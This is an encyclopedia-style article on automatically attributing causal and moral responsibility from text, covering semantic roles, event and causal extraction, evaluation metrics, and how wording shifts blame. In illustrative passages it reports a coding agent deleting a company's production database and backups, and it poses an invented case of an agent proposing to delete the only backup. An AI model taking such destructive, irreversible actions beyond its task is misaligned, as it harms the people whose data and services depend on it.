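# Automated attribution of causal and moral responsibility from text

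## What it means to attribute responsibility from a description

Automated attribution of responsibility uses software to read an account of a harmful event and judge who caused it and who should answer for it. The account can be a news story, a court's statement of the facts, an accident report or the log of an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools such as a command line). The software may name the responsible party, rate each party's responsibility or divide the fault in percentages. A party is any person, organisation or AI system that the account connects with the outcome.

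Psychologists have studied how people make such judgments for decades, in attribution theory, and philosophers and lawyers have argued about them for much longer. Computer scientists came later, first with hand-built models of the reasoning and now mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the harm a model can do when it gets these judgments wrong: it can mislead people who want legal help, blame victims who come to it for mental health advice, or lead a moderation system to treat the victim as the offender.

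### Four questions in one story

The word "responsible" can refer to causation, answerability, blame or liability, so a program can correctly answer a question about one when its user meant another. A party causes an outcome if it brings it about or helps to bring it about. A party is responsible for an outcome if it is answerable for it, to a degree that depends on its causal role, control, knowledge and duties. Blame is the moral criticism a party still deserves after justifications and excuses are considered. Liability is a legal finding that a party must answer for a harm, usually by paying.

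Other writers distinguish slightly different senses of the word. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take four from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, legal liability, moral responsibility and role-responsibility, which is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), gives much the same list in plain words, describing role-responsibility as the question of whose duty it was to do something. Duty is important in what follows, but more as a factor in judging responsibility, blame and liability than as a separate verdict.

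A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person clearly contributed to causing the explosion, but it is very doubtful that they are blameworthy. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor is perhaps not to blame if he had no idea of the side effect. Halpern adds that in a legal argument, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what he knew, so his ignorance may not excuse him in court even if it excuses him morally.

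People can also bear blame for an outcome they did not cause. In another of Halpern's cases, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the ten knows whose. Only one marksman caused the death, but on Halpern's measure each carries a tenth of the blame, because that is the share he should have expected to bear given what he knew. This technical measure is narrower than everyday moral criticism and does not account for excuses such as acting under orders. Causation alone also cannot rank people by how responsible they are. All eleven voters in an 11–0 election are causes of the win, though each seems less responsible for it than a winning voter in a 6–5 election.

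Legal liability can differ from both causal responsibility and blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when acting would have prevented it. The exceptions are people with a special status, people who undertook to help and people who created the danger. A stranger who watches a child drown may therefore deserve severe blame but owe no damages. An employer can owe damages for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024) points out that such vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution. Porter and colleagues make causation a necessary condition of liability in their main scheme and mention the employer's case only as an addition. This keeps the scheme simple, but a program that used it to rule out everyone who didn't cause the harm would sometimes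 wrongly exclude a liable employer.

AI systems are even harder to fit into these categories. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot be liable, because no legal system counts it as a person, and cannot be morally responsible, because it does not act voluntarily. However, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, found that participants ascribed causal responsibility, blame and liability to humans and AI systems to a similar degree. The ratings were clearly higher for humans only on notions such as tasks, authority and obligation. A program that assigns a third of the blame to an AI agent may therefore match public opinion while making what Porter and colleagues would call a conceptual error.

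### One occasion, not the general rule

Philosophers distinguish general (or type) causation, as in "smoking causes cancer", from actual (or token) causation, as in "smoking caused Sam's cancer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the distinction with "drowsy driving causes crashes" and "the drought caused the famine", which refers to a particular famine. General claims can be true despite exceptions. *Generic Causation* notes that "smoking causes cancer" doesn't mean that all smoking does so, just as "dogs have tails" doesn't mean that every dog has one.

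Attributing responsibility from a description requires identifying what actually caused the outcome in a particular case, which a true general claim does not settle. Halpern separates doubt about whether smoking causes cancer from doubt about whether this patient smoked. Even if both doubts are resolved, something else may have caused the harm in this case. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Patricia has a terminal disease but dies first from a morphine overdose caused by a clerical error. A program that relied on general medical knowledge could easily name the disease as the cause.

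### A lost backup

In an invented case, a manager tells an AI agent to free disk space by midnight. An engineer has left the only backup unprotected, and the agent proposes deleting it. Deletion needs one approval. Two reviewers each approve without reading the proposal, and the backup is deleted.

| Party | Part in the loss | What a judgment of blame would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Set the task and the deadline | Whether the manager knew that the backup was at risk |
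| Engineer | Left the backup unprotected | Whether protecting it was this engineer's job |
| AI agent | Proposed the deletion | Whether it had any sign of what the files were, and whether an AI system can deserve blame |
| Each reviewer | Approved without reading | What the approval was for, and whether each counted on the other to check |

The reviewers are the difficult pair. Under the but-for test, the most common legal test of causation, an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Neither approval passes, because the other was enough for the loss to occur, yet it would be odd to conclude that the approvals had nothing to do with the loss. Porter and colleagues prefer the NESS test, which both approvals pass. Under that test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

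Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the tool Cursor misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and all the backups, causing a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The agent is the only culprit in that summary, which is itself AI-generated. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, PocketOS's founder also blamed the cloud provider Railway, whose interface wiped the backups when the main database was deleted. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an AI agent access to production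 code, which implicates PocketOS. The accounts also differ on the size of the harm. Wicho's Spanish-language *Cruce de cables* (2026), which appears to describe the same event, calls the data loss temporary. Software that reads only one of these accounts starts with the suspects its author chose to include.

### From text to verdict

Attributing responsibility from a description begins with identifying the events and the part each party plays in them, which linguists call a semantic role. Here, the manager instructs, the AI agent proposes, and the reviewers approve. The engineer's role is the hardest to capture because the engineer's contribution is an omission, and some philosophers deny that omissions can be causes.

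Next comes the causal structure, a model of which events depended on which. Halpern writes such models as equations over variables that are 1 if a thing happened and 0 if it did not. "Both are needed" becomes a minimum and "either is enough" a maximum, so the lost backup comes out as

loss = min(proposal, backup unprotected, max(approval 1, approval 2)).

A further equation for the proposal would represent the manager's instruction. The verdict depends heavily on what the model includes. Halpern notes that if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can conclude from it that smoking caused Sam's cancer. Similarly, if the software fails to extract an engineer from the text, it can never identify that engineer as a cause. Two closely related models can lead to opposite verdicts, and there may be no single right model. Halpern considers this an advantage because it shifts the dispute to which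 model fits the world better, which is what lawyers already argue about.

Blame depends on mental states and duties as well as causal structure. Yu and colleagues draw five factors from attribution theory. Intention is whether the party meant to do the act, regardless of whether they meant the result. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion, authority or pressure. Foreknowledge is whether the party knew, or should have foreseen, what would follow. Controllability is the practical ability to prevent it, and obligation is the duty to do so. In the backup case, the reviewers had control and probably a duty, but no actual knowledge. The argument about them is mostly over whether "should have foreseen" covers people who did not read the material. The last stage turns all this into a judgment, either a rating for each party or shares of fault that add up to 100%, which lawyers call apportionment.

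Some systems take these steps explicitly, such as the computational models that Mao and Gratch, whose work Yu and colleagues build on, developed from attribution theory. Others give a language model the story and ask for a verdict. In one story from Yu and colleagues, a general orders a strike in an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier under him both know, but the platoon leader picks that building anyway, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates each of the three people's responsibility as "high", "medium", "low" or "no", and separately rates their blame on the same scale.

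A direct verdict takes little work to produce and is possible for any text, including text that no hand-built model was designed to handle. But its errors are hard to diagnose. If an explicit system clears the engineer, a person can check whether it missed the omission, drew the wrong dependency or assumed there was no duty. A bare "low" doesn't show which of these errors, if any, led to it. A language model will write out reasons on request, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Yu and colleagues instead looked for the missing steps inside the models, and could read some of the five factors from the models' internal states.

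### What counts as a right answer

To score a verdict, researchers need a reference answer and a way to measure how well the verdict matches it. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference answer exactly. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the parties, however harsh or lenient each judge is overall. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that expected agreement.

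Accuracy and rank correlation can give opposite assessments of the same model. Suppose the reference answers for the general, the soldier and the platoon leader are "low", "medium" and "high", and a model gives "no", "low" and "medium". Its accuracy is 0 because every answer is one level too low, but its rank correlation is 1 because it puts the three people in the right order. The model is suitable for deciding whom to investigate first, but not for setting damages.

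The choice of reference answer matters more than the choice of measure. One option is the majority judgment of ordinary people. Software that agrees with it predicts what most people would say, which is useful to know, but most people may be unfair. Porter and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an accident is blamed for a wider failure because that person's failure to step in is the easiest thing to see. Software that closely matched the majority would repeat this mistake, and would probably blame the two reviewers unfairly. A majority label also doesn't show how large the majority was.

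Expert labels come from fewer, better-trained judges. Yu and colleagues had two psychology experts rate every question independently, without seeing the five factors. The two chose the same label 86.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing if all four labels were used equally. Their mean kappa was 0.826, which is high. The researchers then kept only the 7,639 questions on which both experts agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases that divide experts, which are presumably the ones where a user would most want help. Yu and colleagues say they aim to compare models with human judgment, without assuming that human judgment is rational, and they do not treat the labels as moral truth.

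A court's finding has real consequences, and the judge has usually heard both sides. But law varies from place to place, so software's agreement with courts in one country is weak evidence that it will agree with courts in another. A court also rules only on the parties before it. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party held criminally liable. Prosecutors had not charged Uber's self-driving unit, despite what Porter and colleagues call well-documented engineering failures. Software trained on that outcome could wrongly learn that only the driver was at fault.

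Software that attributes responsibility among AI agents can also be tested against annotated traces. A trace is the step-by-step record of what the agents wrote, did and received during a task, and an annotator marks the agent and the step that made the task fail. Software that agrees with the annotator can find where a run went wrong, which is most of what a developer needs to fix it. In the backup case, the annotator would probably mark the proposal to delete, because the engineer's lapse came before the trace began and the approval appears as the same single line whether or not the reviewer read anything.

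## Extracting who did what: semantic roles, events and causal links

Software that attributes responsibility in explicit steps must first turn sentences into records of who did what to whom. Researchers in natural language processing usually split this work into three tasks. Semantic role labeling finds the participants of each verb in a sentence. Event extraction gathers what a document reports about each event. Causal relation extraction identifies which events led to which others. Researchers did not design these tasks to assign responsibility, and some of the tasks' conventions discard facts that a judgment of responsibility needs.

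### Roles within a sentence

A role labeler first finds the predicate, usually a verb, and chooses its sense in the sentence. For example, "left" means "departed" in "the engineer left the building" but "allowed to remain" in "the engineer left the backup unprotected." The labeler then marks the argument spans, the words that name the participants and circumstances, and gives each span a role. Many systems mark the spans and assign their roles in one step by tagging each word as the beginning of a span with a particular role, inside such a span, or outside all spans.

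The labels often come from PropBank, a body of text that linguists annotated by hand, with a dictionary of verb senses. ARG0 marks the agent role, the one who does the action. ARG1 marks the thing acted on. The meaning of higher numbers depends on the verb, so that ARG2 of "tell" is the listener. ARGM marks modifiers such as time, place and manner. In the invented case of the lost backup, the main verbs would receive roughly these labels:

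| Sentence | Predicate | ARG0 | ARG1 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager told an AI agent to free disk space by midnight. | told | a manager | to free disk space by midnight | ARG2: an AI agent |
| An engineer had left the only backup unprotected. | left | an engineer | the only backup | "unprotected", the state it stayed in |
| The AI agent proposed deleting the backup. | proposed | the AI agent | deleting the backup | none |
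| Two reviewers approved the proposal without reading it. | approved | two reviewers | the proposal | ARGM: without reading it |
| The backup was deleted. | deleted | none | the backup | none |

The labels follow meaning, not word order. "The backup" is the grammatical subject of the last sentence but is still ARG1. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) gives the example "The model was fine-tuned by engineers", in which "engineers" is ARG0 even though it comes after the verb. A labeler can identify the doer in a passive sentence as long as the sentence names one.

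FrameNet, another hand-annotated resource, groups words by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and names the roles after that situation. Its frame for destroying has a Destroyer, which must be a conscious being, and a separate Cause, which can be an event or a thing. PropBank would label both ARG0. FrameNet's distinction separates a saboteur from a power surge, but an AI agent that wipes a disk fits neither role well. FrameNet's annotators also record when a sentence omits a participant that the frame requires, such as the doer in "The backup was deleted", while PropBank's annotation of that sentence just has no ARG0.

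The linguist David Dowty argued in 1991 that the agent role has no sharp boundary. He described a "proto-agent" by the properties a verb can imply about a participant: volition, awareness or perception, causing an event or a change in another participant, movement, and existing independently of the event. The participant with the most of these properties normally becomes the subject of an active sentence. In 2015 Reisinger and colleagues turned this idea into an annotation task in which people rated how likely it was that a participant chose to be involved, was aware of being involved, or made the event happen.

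Volition, awareness and causing a change are the aspects of semantic roles closest to the ingredients of responsibility. But Dowty's properties cover only what a verb implies. "Murder" implies that the killer meant to kill, while "kill" doesn't. "Approve" implies that the reviewers chose to approve and knew they were doing so, but leaves open whether they knew what the proposal contained.

### How accurate role labelers are

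The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the software's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the reference labels that the software finds). A label normally counts as right only if its span matches the reference word for word.

For years large language models did worse on this task than encoder models such as BERT, which label words instead of generating text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, beat the encoders with a system that looks up each candidate predicate in PropBank's dictionary, adds its explanation and permitted roles to the prompt, and has the model check its own output for up to three rounds. The system had to find the predicates itself, and scored 85.61 on CoNLL-2012, a standard English test set, against 85.45 for the best encoder. On CoNLL-2009 it scored 89.07 against 88.70 on news text, and 81.14 against 80.40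 on out-of-domain text. It led by more on two Chinese test sets, by 2.74 and 1.39 points.

The paper credits retrieval and self-correction, but its scores suggest that fine-tuning (further training on labeled sentences) accounted for most of the improvement. The same model with the same aids but no fine-tuning scored 6.88 on CoNLL-2012. On the Chinese Proposition Bank, the researchers used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 3.39 without fine-tuning, 80.39 with fine-tuning but none of the aids, and 88.31 with both. Removing self-correction alone lowered the score by little more than a point.

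Encoders also remain competitive. Youm and colleagues built a labeler that reached F1 scores on English CoNLL-2012 data of 86.15 with BERT, 87.07 with the related encoder RoBERTa and 87.49 with DeBERTa. AllenNLP, the older tool it replaces, scored 86.72 and took about ten times as long as the BERT version. Their labeler receives the predicates in advance, so the fairer comparison is with Li, Chen and colleagues' system, which scored 88.12 under the same condition. Youm and colleagues call their approach dependency-informed because they use a map of the grammatical dependencies between words to diagnose the labeler's errors, such as giving two neighbouring spans the same role. This analysis does not affect the F1 scores.

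The same researchers also prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, without examples. It scored about 42, and 44 when the prompt included the grammatical map. Li, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT reached 82.8 when given the predicate and similar labeled sentences. This suggests that general models score lower largely because they are unfamiliar with PropBank's conventions, and less because they fail to understand who did what.

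Some labeling errors hardly matter for responsibility. In one of Youm and colleagues' examples, the prompted model found the right participant even though it gave ARG0 as "Fruit" and the reference had a long phrase beginning "Fruit that shows a hint of black". But an equally small error could turn "two reviewers" into "reviewers" and lose the number of parties. Modifiers also deserve attention because they made up 48% of the differences between the new labeler and AllenNLP, and because in the backup case the modifier "without reading it" is the main evidence of carelessness.

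### From sentences to events

An incident report rarely describes an event in a single sentence, so event extraction works across sentences. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. The software first finds a trigger, the word that most clearly signals that something happened. It then assigns the event a type, fills in the arguments from anywhere in the document, and resolves coreference by deciding which mentions describe the same occurrence. Finally, it links the events to one another.

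For the lost backup, the trigger is "deleted", the type might be "data loss", and the backup is the thing lost. But the type has to be on the software's list. ACE 2005, the classic benchmark, has 33 types, such as attacks, arrests and elections, but none for deleting a file. Even a suitable type can lack a slot that is needed. *CMNIE* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese military news, includes a type for accidents, defined as unexpected harmful incidents. That type has slots for the subject, result, date and location, but not for the cause.

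Coreference can supply the agent that a passive sentence omits. If a later sentence mentions "the AI agent's deletion of the backup", merging the two mentions fills the empty agent role. But a system can also merge mentions that should stay separate. Deletion comes up three times in the story: in the AI agent's proposal, in the rule that deletion needs one approval, and in the loss itself. Only the last is a deletion that happened. Conversely, the single trigger "approve" in "Two reviewers each approve" stands for two events.

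Without examples or training, GPT-5.1 scored 39.4 on CMNIE for triggers with their types and 31.8 for arguments with their roles. The best trained extractors scored 70.3 and 53.9. Ten annotators who independently labeled the same 500 texts agreed at 87.4 and 74.6, so people also find arguments harder. The language models lost some of their points by marking spans slightly too long. When the researchers accepted spans up to two tokens too long, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 29.5 to 43.7 on arguments.

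Those texts average only about 60 tokens. Scores are also low for arguments scattered across whole documents. In *AnchorCredit* (2026), language models linked arguments to events in RAMS, a set of news documents, with an F1 of about 44. In *Learning to Generate and Extract* (2026), which tests extraction without labeled examples of the target roles or documents, the best system scored between 32 and 47. However, scores can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction* (2025), a study of chemistry texts, changing only the prompt moved GPT-5-mini's trigger score between 11.51 and 79.75. A low score without examples may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

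"Why" and "how" matter most in an accident report, but they are harder to extract than "who" and "when". In *ANCHOR*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran six extraction methods on small open-weight models. The average F1 was between 48.6 and 53.9 for who, what, when and where, but 36.3 for why and 20.9 for how. In one of their examples, residents of an Indian town protest a delay in road repairs by planting banana saplings in the road. The delay answers "why" and the planting answers "how", but each is also an event with its own participants, so a system that fills six slots for one main event easily confuses them.

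The strongest models probably do much better than this. For most of the datasets in this comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote or revised the reference answers and GPT-6-Astra reviewed them before people made a final check. The researchers evidently trusted these models to produce the answer key, but the benchmark would be a poor test of models that helped produce its answers.

### Which event led to which

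Event causality identification is the task of deciding whether one event in a pair caused the other. The lost backup story has at least six events (the instruction, the engineer's lapse, the proposal, two approvals and the deletion), which form 15 pairs. A causal link is explicit when the text has a cue such as "because" or "led to", and implied when the reader must infer it. Every link in the backup story is implied. For example, the reader must use the order of events and the rule that deletion needs one approval to infer that the approvals allowed the deletion.

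A "yes" can also cover different kinds of contribution. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for example, counts preconditions as causal relations. Under that definition, the missing protection and the approval would both get a causal link to the loss, but the links would not show that the missing protection left the backup exposed while the approval set off the deletion.

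Language models tend to report causal links that aren't there. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SERE*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on news stories from the EventStoryLine dataset. Its recall was 82.9% and its precision 28.4%, so about seven in ten of the links it reported were wrong. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, call this causal hallucination. One explanation they offer is that writers often point out causal links but rarely mention that two events are unrelated, so models see few examples of unrelated events described as such. The problem can be worse in very small models, though Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, reduced it by fine-tuning them on written-out reasoning. Models in the Qwen family often make the opposite error, answering that the text gives too little information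 when it gives enough.

Hao and colleagues gave the model two worked examples, one causal and one not, chosen for their structural similarity to the case at hand. Precision on EventStoryLine rose to 48.3%, but recall fell to 51.5%. This trade-off matters for attribution because a false link adds a suspect and a missed link removes one. An investigator who will check every lead can tolerate false links much more easily than a program that divides the fault without checking them.

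The scores also depend heavily on which event pairs the test includes. On the Causal-TimeBank dataset, the same method scored an F1 of 20.0 in the main experiment and 86.8 in a second set-up that kept only the sentences containing the two events and built its non-causal examples by random pairing. A real incident report is closer to the main experiment, since it mentions many events and most pairs are not causally linked.

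Newer models do better, though on a different kind of test. In *From Single- to Cross-Document*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) built multiple-choice questions from Chinese news. They removed pairs with overt cues such as "because" and favoured pairs that models such as GPT-4o had got wrong. With four options, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the causal relation correctly 67.8% of the time within a document and 70.5% across documents, while GPT-5.2-Pro scored 63.7% and 64.1%. Both were better at recognising real events among the candidates, with F1 scores of 85.5 and 84.0. The hardest causal task was to pick out all the longest causal chains running through several documents, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.1%, GPT-5.2-Pro 43.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 21.6%. Claude's lead may be slightly inflated, because when three other models disagreed on a label, the researchers used a stronger model to settle it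 and gave Claude Opus 4.5 as an example, although people reviewed all the final questions.

Models are particularly weak on cases with several causes. When Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini classify the structure of true causal links, both found mostly direct links and chains, and rarely colliders, in which separate causes meet in one effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the news stories contain few colliders or the models miss them. The lost backup is a collider, as are most cases where responsibility has to be divided. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that models do well on short texts with simple causal structures, but much worse at judging how strongly each of several causes contributed in a long text.

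Causal links alone are not enough to assign responsibility, although their survey gives "responsibility assignment" as the practical use of causal attribution. Even a complete and correct set of links for the backup case would not show what the reviewers knew or whose job it was to protect the file.

### What the records leave out

In "The engineer left the backup unprotected", the verb "left" gives the engineer's lapse a predicate. "The backup had no protection" reports the same fact without mentioning the engineer. If the account instead reads "The engineer did not protect the backup", a PropBank labeler keeps the engineer as ARG0 and marks the negation, but an event extractor may then discard the sentence. Wen and colleagues count it as an annotation error to mark something that did not happen as an event, whether it is negated, planned or hypothetical. This rule is sensible for a timeline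 of the news, but in attribution it removes omissions, along with anyone whose only contribution was an omission.

To find an omission that the text never states, software would need a description of the duty and would have to check that no matching action appears. Accounts seldom state duties. A colleague writing up the lost backup would assume that readers know who looks after backups, and that information may be in a job description or an access policy. Even with that document, general role labels would not be enough. According to *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026), PropBank and FrameNet do not capture the normative structure of legal text, and the study instead uses a labeler trained on 4,463 sentences of Dutch law.

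When a passive sentence omits the doer and no other sentence names it, the software can leave the agent role empty or guess. An empty role is more useful because it shows an investigator what to ask. Language models do not reliably leave the role empty. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, directly prompted models returned between 1.4 and 3.4 answers for every reference answer. A program that fills the gap with the most prominent party in the text would probably name the AI agent here.

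Sometimes the agent role is filled correctly but doesn't show which people were responsible. ARG0 is the script in "A cleanup script deleted the backup" and the company in "The company deleted the data". The script is a tool that someone wrote and someone ran, and the company is many people with different duties. PocketOS's founder complained that Railway's interface had wiped the company's backups, and a labeler would put the interface in the agent role. Identifying the people who designed the interface, or those who relied on it, requires facts about ownership and control that these labels don't record.

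### One missing reviewer

Suppose the incident report reads "Priya approved the request, and so did Tom." The words "so did Tom" contain no form of "approve", so a labeler that collects only the arguments of "approved" will find Priya and miss Tom. With both reviewers in the record, neither approval passes the but-for test, because the other was enough. Without Tom, the causal model shrinks to

loss = min(proposal, backup unprotected, Priya's approval).

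Now setting her approval to 0 brings the loss to 0. Priya passes the but-for test and seems to have been able to prevent the loss alone, while Tom is not considered as a possible cause. A program that split the fault equally among the parties it found would give Priya 25% instead of 20%, and Tom nothing.

Such gaps could be common. Li, Chen and colleagues' system had a recall of about 86% on CoNLL-2012. If software found each of the five parties in the backup case with that probability, independently of the others, it would find all five only 47% of the time (0.86 to the fifth power). Real accounts usually name people more than once, which improves the chance of finding them. But someone who contributed by doing nothing may be mentioned once or not at all, so the engineer is still the party the software is most likely to miss.

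## How wording changes who gets blamed

A description of a harmful event reflects the writer's choices as well as the event. *Dead or Murdered?* (Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues, 2022) lists several possible captions for a road accident, including "Cyclist slams into car door", "Car driver opens door and hits cyclist" and "Collision between bike and car". All three could be true of the same crash, but a semantic role labeler would probably give the agent role to the cyclist in the first, to the driver in the second and to nobody in the third. Wording can also sway a language model asked directly who is responsible, and the people whose judgments serve as reference answers.

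### One fire, two reports

*How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) tested the effect on people with two versions of a story about a restaurant fire. In the agentive version, Mrs. Smith is the subject of the verbs that describe the accident. She flops her napkin on a candle, ignites the napkin, topples the candle and overturns the table. In the non-agentive version, the napkin flops and ignites, the candle topples and the table overturns. The two versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. The non-agentive version avoids the passive ("the napkin was ignited"), which would still imply that someone did it.

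Each participant read one version, rated Mrs. Smith's blame and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay. In a second experiment, participants also learned that an independent panel had rated her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8, and decided only how much she should pay. The third experiment used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which part of Janet Jackson's costume came off during a dance move by Justin Timberlake. Participants divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance, and proposed fines.

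| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Agentive | Non-agentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | 236 | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Restaurant fire | 236 | Payment | $935 | $689 |
| Restaurant fire with a panel's rating | 179 | Payment | $731 | $578 |
| Super Bowl | 589 | Timberlake's share of blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |
| Super Bowl | 589 | Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

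In the second experiment, the wording changed the payment by $153, compared with $189 for raising the panel's rating from 1 to 4. In the third, the wording still affected the answers of participants who watched a video of the incident before or after reading about it. It did not affect the blame they gave Jackson, whose actions both versions described in the same way.

These readers were not necessarily mistaken. "She flopped her napkin on the candle" describes something Mrs. Smith did, while "her napkin flopped" leaves open whether she touched it. A reader may also reasonably assume that a writer who chose the second wording meant to suggest an accident. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that the two wordings may not carry the same information. This explanation is less likely for the Super Bowl experiment, because those participants could see on video what Timberlake did.

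*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two fire experiments using a plan made public in advance. A large sample of English speakers in the United States showed the original effects. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, agentive wording raised blame less and had no detectable effect on the payment in either experiment. The original participants were also students, so student status alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

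Differences between languages matter for software that translates a report before judging it. Fausey and Boroditsky describe a California case in which a Spanish-speaking defendant said "se me cayó", roughly "it happened to me that she fell". The court heard the natural English translation, "I dropped her."

The evidence that wording changes blame is weaker when an AI system appears to have caused the harm. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital. In the agentive version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the other version the recommendation "was generated by" it. The AI system's average responsibility rating was almost the same in both, at 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. In a statistical model,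 agentive wording raised the AI system's rating among students with little experience of AI and lowered the company's rating overall. However, the company's raw average was slightly higher with agentive wording (72.1 against 69.3), so the finding about the company depends heavily on the model.

Wording can also shift blame towards victims. Niemi and Young (2016) had people read accounts of crimes and judge both the victim and the perpetrator. In one experiment, participants blamed the victim less when the language of rape accounts focused on the perpetrator instead of the victim. Niemi and Young cite earlier work that linked passive sentences such as "X was assaulted by Y", which make the victim the grammatical subject, to a stronger perception that the victim had caused the assault. People who put more weight on loyalty, obedience to authority and purity also blamed victims more, even after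 the researchers controlled for politics.

### Wording and verdicts outside the laboratory

Similar patterns appear in real trials. In the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 77% of cases containing "burned it" and 57% of those containing "it burned". For "broke it" and "it broke", the figures were 76% and 70%.

*Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame* (Zhou, Smith and Lee, 2021) analysed more than 22,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and other users judge who was in the wrong. Posters whom users blamed differed from those whom users cleared in how often they wrote about themselves in the passive, and in how often they appeared as the agent (the one acting) or the patient (the one acted on). These features also helped predict the verdicts.

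In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh (2023) ran a role labeler over 32,696 posts and estimated an odds ratio for each feature. The odds of blame are the probability that users blame the author divided by the probability that they don't, and the odds ratio is the factor by which these odds change when the feature rises by one unit. The odds ratio was 1.93 for authors in the agent role and 0.53 for authors in the patient role. Users blamed the author in about 38% of the posts. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 1.93 would raise the probability of blame to 54%, and one of 0.53 would lower it to 24%.

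These figures are less precise than they look. The feature is probably the share of mentions in which the author has that role, so a one-unit rise would be a very large change. The reported p-values of 0.05 and 0.03 come from a separate correlation test, so they don't show how uncertain the odds ratios are.

More importantly, neither forum study can show that the wording caused the verdict. Someone who smashed a roommate's phone will probably write "I smashed his phone", and someone whose phone was smashed will write "he smashed my phone". Users may then be blaming the first writer for the act rather than responding to the wording. Guilt could also affect how people write about themselves. Fausey and Boroditsky give the same warning about the Old Bailey, where witnesses may have used agentive language more often when the defendant was guilty. Their experiments avoid this problem by keeping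 the event fixed and assigning the wording.

Some software nevertheless uses grammar to measure blame. In *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court*, Langen (2022) counted how often victims were grammatical subjects in US appellate court opinions, citing Niemi and Young's work as a reason. The results did not clearly show that the movement had changed the courts' language. The count is also a rough measure of victim-blaming, since "She identified her attacker" makes the victim the subject without blaming her.

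### Measuring blame and extracting accusations

Minnema and colleagues had 240 people rate 400 sentences from Italian news reports on femicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Each person judged either what the sentence focused on, what it presented as the cause of death, or whom it accused. On a scale from 0 to 5, focus on the murderer averaged 3.90 for active sentences about killing ("he killed her"), 1.95 for passive ones and 0.97 for those that referred to the death only with a noun.

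The researchers then trained models to predict the ratings. The best one explained 61% of the variation in how strongly sentences seemed to accuse the murderer, but only 24% for the victim. A much simpler model that just counted words reached 49% for the murderer, so words such as "killer" and "kills" account for much of the predictive accuracy. Sentences rarely seemed to accuse the victim, with an average rating of 0.49, which may have left the models too few examples to learn from.

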